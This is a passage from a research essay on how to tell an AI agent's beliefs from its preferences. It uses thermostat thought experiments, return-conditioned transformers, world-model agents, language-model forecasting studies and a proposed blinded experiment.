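| Window opens above | 24 | 27 | 27 |
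| Alarm sounds below | 17 | 20 | 13 |

The window alone would not distinguish B from C, but the alarm does, because B's sounds too early and C's too late. B's sensor is wrong by the same amount at every temperature, whereas C's estimate is too close to 21 whether the room is warmer or colder than that. A second task should therefore include states on both sides of the suspected target.

Changing the target gives a clearer result. If A's setpoint rises to 23, its window and alarm work as before. If C's goal prior rises to 23, its window opens above 25 and its alarm sounds below 11. The biases in B and C affect everything that uses the estimate, while the setpoints in A and B affect only the heating.

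A researcher can run this test on a network by prompting it to report the same quantity plainly, or by steering along the direction found in the first task and checking whether answers in the second task shift. If the network has a separate estimate for each task, a false belief may affect only one of them and be mistaken for a preference. A desire can also be mistaken for a belief because it can affect several activities, as when someone who wants to lose weight eats less and walks more. The second task should therefore be one in which the outcome doesn't matter to the agent.

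### Changing the outcome's worth and the action's effect

Psychologists who study animal learning face a similar problem when a rat presses a lever for food. In outcome devaluation, they train the rat, then make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then offer the lever without delivering any food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If it presses less, its pressing depends on what the food is worth to it.

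In contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before but now arrives equally often whether or not the rat presses the lever. A rat that presses less must be sensitive to the effect of pressing. Yon and colleagues cite 1994 work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine for the view that goal-directed action needs two separate associations, one between actions and outcomes and one between outcomes and values.

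The agent in the corridor with two doors shows why an experimenter needs both procedures. It prefers red to blue, expects red with probability 0.6 behind the right-hand door and 0.2 behind the left, and goes right 74% of the time. If the experimenter makes it indifferent between the colours, it goes right 54% of the time. If she instead makes red equally likely behind both doors, and the agent learns this, it goes right 50% of the time. These results are similar, but the two agents behave differently if she then makes them prefer blue. The agent that had been made indifferent goes left 67% of the time without learning anything more about the doors, whereas the agent that learned the new probabilities still chooses at random.

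Turning each heater down until it defends 19 °C is the equivalent of devaluation. In a room at 18 °C, this leaves A's and B's estimates unchanged but lowers C's from 19.5 to 18.5 °C. So changing how desirable a room temperature is changes C's estimate of it. Making the action useless by disconnecting the heating elements doesn't distinguish the heaters. All three keep raising their commanded power because none of them has a model of what the power does. A planner with such a model would stop.

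Varying the goal can also reveal beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent competently pursues a range of goals, its policy determines an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions. For example, an experimenter could have the corridor agent enter the right-hand door ten times and let it choose between two ways to succeed: seeing red at most r times, or more than r times. An agent that believes red has a probability of 0.6 should choose "more" when r is 5 and "at most" when r is 6. An agent that believes the probability is 0.9 should still choose "more" when r is 8 and switch to "at most" when r is 9. This works if the agent adopts whatever goal the experimenter sets. If it also likes red for its own sake, it will choose "more" too often, and she will overestimate the probability it assigns to red.

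Habits also complicate these tests, because an animal or a network can keep repeating a familiar action even when the outcome has lost its value or the action no longer produces it. A policy trained on a fixed reward may have no input representing that reward for the experimenter to change. To devalue the reward, she would have to find a representation of it inside the network and steer that.

### Networks conditioned on a high return

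Some sequence models receive their goal as a prediction. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) learns from records of past episodes, which list the state, the action and the return (the total reward still to come) at each step. The user then enters a high target return, and the network produces the action that tended to accompany such a return in the records.

In a random environment, a high return may be due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles that lose on average. The training data contain each action equally often. Among the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and a third used the same gamble, which has an average return of −2.5. This gamble must therefore return 1 half the time and −6 on average otherwise. A network that copies the episodes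 with a return of 1 gets an average return of −0.17, and more data will not help.

Paster and colleagues tested for the problem on this task and on two games that involve chance. They compared the Decision Transformer with CQL, a method that learns the long-term value of actions, and with their own remedy, ESPER. The highest possible expected score in each task was 1, and they averaged scores over three training runs.

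| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. One action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other gives 6 or 4, so the expected returns are 0 and 5. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 10 chooses the first action, because only that action ever produced 10. If asked for 6, it chooses the second.

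The fourth test would reveal this, because the network responds to a change in the target but hardly at all to a change in the odds. If the first action yielded 10 only once in a hundred tries, a network trained on enough records and asked for 10 would still choose it every time.

Whether the network has a false belief is less clear. It has correctly learned that every episode with a return of 10 began with the first action, and the error comes from using this fact to choose what to do. The case is clearer in the Trajectory Transformer, a related network that also predicts states and rewards. Villaflor and colleagues show that even if it predicts every transition in their example correctly, it still picks the risky action, because its search keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return. A probe for the odds would find 0.5, and the same forecast would give the right answer in a second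 task. The optimism is in the search, so only the fourth test would detect it.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a network conditioned on a goal reliably achieves it if and only if conditioning on success does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to actions. This suggests testing networks that predict their surroundings by comparing their predictions for the same actions with and without the goal. Any difference means that the network's predictions assume good luck when it is given the goal.

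ESPER follows from the same result. It sorts past episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help to predict the environment's responses, then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the network on those labels. In the example from Villaflor and colleagues, the groups could be the two actions, with labels of 0 and 5, and a network asked for the highest label would choose the second action. Villaflor and colleagues instead train one network for the agent's behaviour and another for the world, then choose the behaviour with the best worst case. The worst cases here are −10 and 4, so this also selects the second action. In simulated driving, where the other cars may not cooperate, they report better results than earlier methods.

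Researchers have since proposed other fixes. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists methods that separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't, or that replace the return with a measure of how much better an action is than the usual one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels past episodes so that the network can handle opponents as well as chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the basic method, conditioning on return, recovers the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to one best action.

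### Agents with a learned world model

Other agents learn to predict the world and the reward separately. *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) uses the best-known example, Dreamer, for comparison. Dreamer learns a compressed state from which it can reconstruct both its observations and its rewards. It then simulates sequences of future states and trains its behaviour on the rewards it predicts for them.

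Mazzaglia and colleagues built a deep active-inference agent, which uses neural networks for its model and its choices. Instead of a reward, it is given a preferred outcome, such as an image of the goal, and learns to reach states that match it. The network that infers the present state receives the previous state, the last action and the current observation, but not the preferred outcome, which affects only the training of the agent's behaviour. For that training, they also assume that the agent can change its actions but not the way the world works. This assumption rules out the optimism of exact control as inference.

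In theory, the agent should pass the first test, because the goal should not directly affect its state estimate when its actions are blocked. The goal still influences the estimate indirectly, because the agent collects its own training data while pursuing the goal. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that the agent reached its goals about as well as agents with hand-designed rewards, but they did not examine its state estimates for bias.

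The test would show even less about Tschantz and colleagues' agent, which treats reward as another observation and has a preference distribution over it. The agent sees the true state of its environment in every task, so it has no state estimate for a preference to distort, and any optimism would have to be in its predictions.

A world model with no systematic bias can still produce optimistic plans. Suppose an agent compares ten actions whose true reward is 0, and its reward predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 1.5 on average, or about 2.5 with a hundred actions. Each prediction is right on average, but the agent chooses the action whose reward it overestimates most. A researcher who looked only at the chosen actions would conclude that the model was optimistic. Comparing the errors for chosen actions with those for randomly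 picked actions avoids this mistake.

### Whether language models forecast what they favour

A wishful forecaster gives an outcome a higher probability because it wants that outcome. To test for this, an experimenter has to vary what the forecaster wants while keeping the evidence the same. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Mayraz in which people's beliefs shifted towards the outcomes that paid them, even though the stakes were assigned at random and so carried no information about what would happen.

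Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a related bias in 16 language models. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each model separately for the probability of the good outcome and the probability of the bad one. Their score is

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

with both probabilities in per cent. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7, which they describe as pessimism.

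But the score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change it. A model that gave a good outcome 90% and a bad one 10%, when the two were equally likely, would score 0. A model that gave 60% to both would score +20. The example in the paper's abstract, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, scores −15. The positive scores therefore show that most models' answers add up to more than 100%, not that the models favour good outcomes.

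The paper's breakdown of the scores is more informative. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave good outcomes a probability of about 57% and bad ones about 56%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them about 43% and 49%. The scenarios are invented and have no true probabilities, so we can't tell whether either model was wrong. The good outcomes were also those that people would consider good, which may not be the ones a model is disposed to bring about.

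Some of Cho and Koshiyama's other results bear on the second test. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it accurately. Replacing one favourable sentence about the scenario with an unfavourable one lowered the estimates by about 20 points in GPT-5.4 and 26 in Claude Sonnet. Forecasts that respond this much to the evidence behave like beliefs, even if they are biased.

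The best evidence for the third test comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether another player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will have the higher average result. For 500 cases of each kind, they asked each model 16 questions. In some they asked for a probability, in others for a decision, and in some they spelled out the stakes. For example, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm is equivalent to setting a threshold of 33% for acting.

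Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. They assume that the log-odds of choosing an action rise linearly with the log-odds of this belief, and each question has its own threshold. For the most capable language models, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well, with a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

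This suggests that capable models use one estimate for many purposes, as the third test requires of a belief. It doesn't show that the estimate is free of preference, because heaters B and C also use one estimate for everything. As with the four agents and the lamp, a preference could raise every belief without changing any decision if the decision thresholds rose by the same amount. The stated probabilities would rise too, but only someone who knew the correct ones would notice. Smolin and Wilder could look for this bias by randomly telling a model either that it will do better if the patient has the disease or that it will do better if the patient doesn't, then comparing the beliefs they infer in the two cases.

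Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probability is the one behind its decisions. They ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the patient, the decision would not help predict the true diagnosis once the probability was known. The decisions did help in four medical settings, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information, although the difference was small for the strongest models.

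Yamin and colleagues start from a practical problem. A medical assistant may fail to ask a follow-up question because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it prefers not to bother the patient, and a developer would have to fix these two faults differently. Their method assumes nothing about a model's preferences except that they depend on the action and the patient's true condition, not on the details of the case. They explain that without this restriction, preferences that vary with the details could produce the same choices as beliefs about the diagnosis.

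### Results that can mislead

A probe can find information that the network never uses. A network that watches a room through a camera might represent the colour of the curtains, and a probe could read it accurately even though it has no effect on the heating. A biased temperature estimate could also have no effect. Before drawing conclusions from a probe, a researcher should patch or steer what it found and confirm that the behaviour changes.

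Activations may also mix how good an outcome is with how likely it is. Many agents learn a value for each state, which is roughly the reward they can expect from there, and this depends on both the size of the reward and its probability. Suppose a researcher varies the probability of a reward between 0.2 and 0.8, and its size between 1 and 4. A signal that represents value will be the same for a small chance of the large reward as for a large chance of the small one, since the expected reward is 0.8 in both cases, while a signal that represents likelihood will differ. Testing only large, likely rewards and small, unlikely ones would not separate the two signals. Dreamer needs this check because its state has to help predict rewards as well as observations.

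Training can also reward optimism because it makes an agent explore. Bayes-UCBVI, one of the learning algorithms that Kandemir and Çelikok study, gives the agent a deliberately false prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes an imaginary state with a reward above 1. The agent initially expects untried actions to lead there, so it tries them. If the prior has the weight of one observation, the probability the agent assigns to reaching the imaginary state falls to 0.5 after it tries an action once and to 0.01 after 99 tries.

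Early in training, an agent with an exploration bonus would pursue an outcome that it overestimated. The overestimate would come from the bonus, and would be neither a lasting goal nor an ordinary mistake. An examiner could identify it by plotting the agent's optimism against the number of times it had tried each action, because the bonus shrinks with experience and a goal does not. Some agents explore without such a bonus. The agent of Tschantz and colleagues looks for information about how its world works. In their version of the mountain-car task, which gives a reward only at the top of the hill, it reached the best possible performance after a single trial, while a version that pursued reward alone usually failed.

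### An experiment with all four tests

None of these studies ran all four tests on one network, and none used probes, patching or steering to separate a preference from a belief. Other studies may have. A useful experiment would start with networks trained to work like the three heaters, so that the researchers already know the right answer for each one.

Each network would control the heating, window and alarm in a simulated room. Its inputs would be a noisy sensor, a target between 17 and 25 °C that varies from episode to episode and, in some episodes, readings from an accurate thermometer. Ten networks of type A would learn with an accurate sensor and keep it. Ten of type B would learn the same way, then receive a sensor that reads 3 degrees low, with their targets lowered by 3 degrees to compensate. For type C, training would pull the network's temperature estimate halfway to the target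 and make the heating depend on the gap between the estimate and the sensor reading.

A second team would then run the tests without knowing which network was which. The table gives the results the team should expect when each network acts to keep the temperature at 21 °C.

| Test | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating disconnected, room at 18: estimate | 18 | 15 | 19.5 |
| Many accurate thermometer readings: defended temperature | 21 | 18 | 21 |
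| Window opens above / alarm sounds below | 24 / 17 | 27 / 20 | 27 / 13 |
| Target lowered by 2 degrees, room at 18: estimate | 18 | 15 | 18.5 |

A probe fitted to the true temperature would hide the biases, so the team would also need another way to put the estimates on the right scale. It could use the points at which the network opens the window and sounds the alarm, then steer the estimate to confirm that the heating responds as well. If the team guessed the types at random, it would get 16 or more of the 30 right only about one time in fifty.

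The researchers could then add harder cases, such as a type B network that relies so heavily on its sensor that the thermometer readings hardly affect it. This network would look like type A in the second test, but its alarm would still sound at 20 °C. Another case would be a network with an exploration bonus, which the researchers should recognise because the bonus fades with experience. They could then run the same tests on networks whose workings nobody designed, such as a sequence model conditioned on a high return or a language model with randomly assigned stakes.

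The hardest case would be a network built like the heater that displays an accurate temperature estimate but sets its power from a separate prediction of 21 °C. It would give type A's results in every row of the table, because thermometer readings would not change the prediction, and the prediction would affect only the heating.
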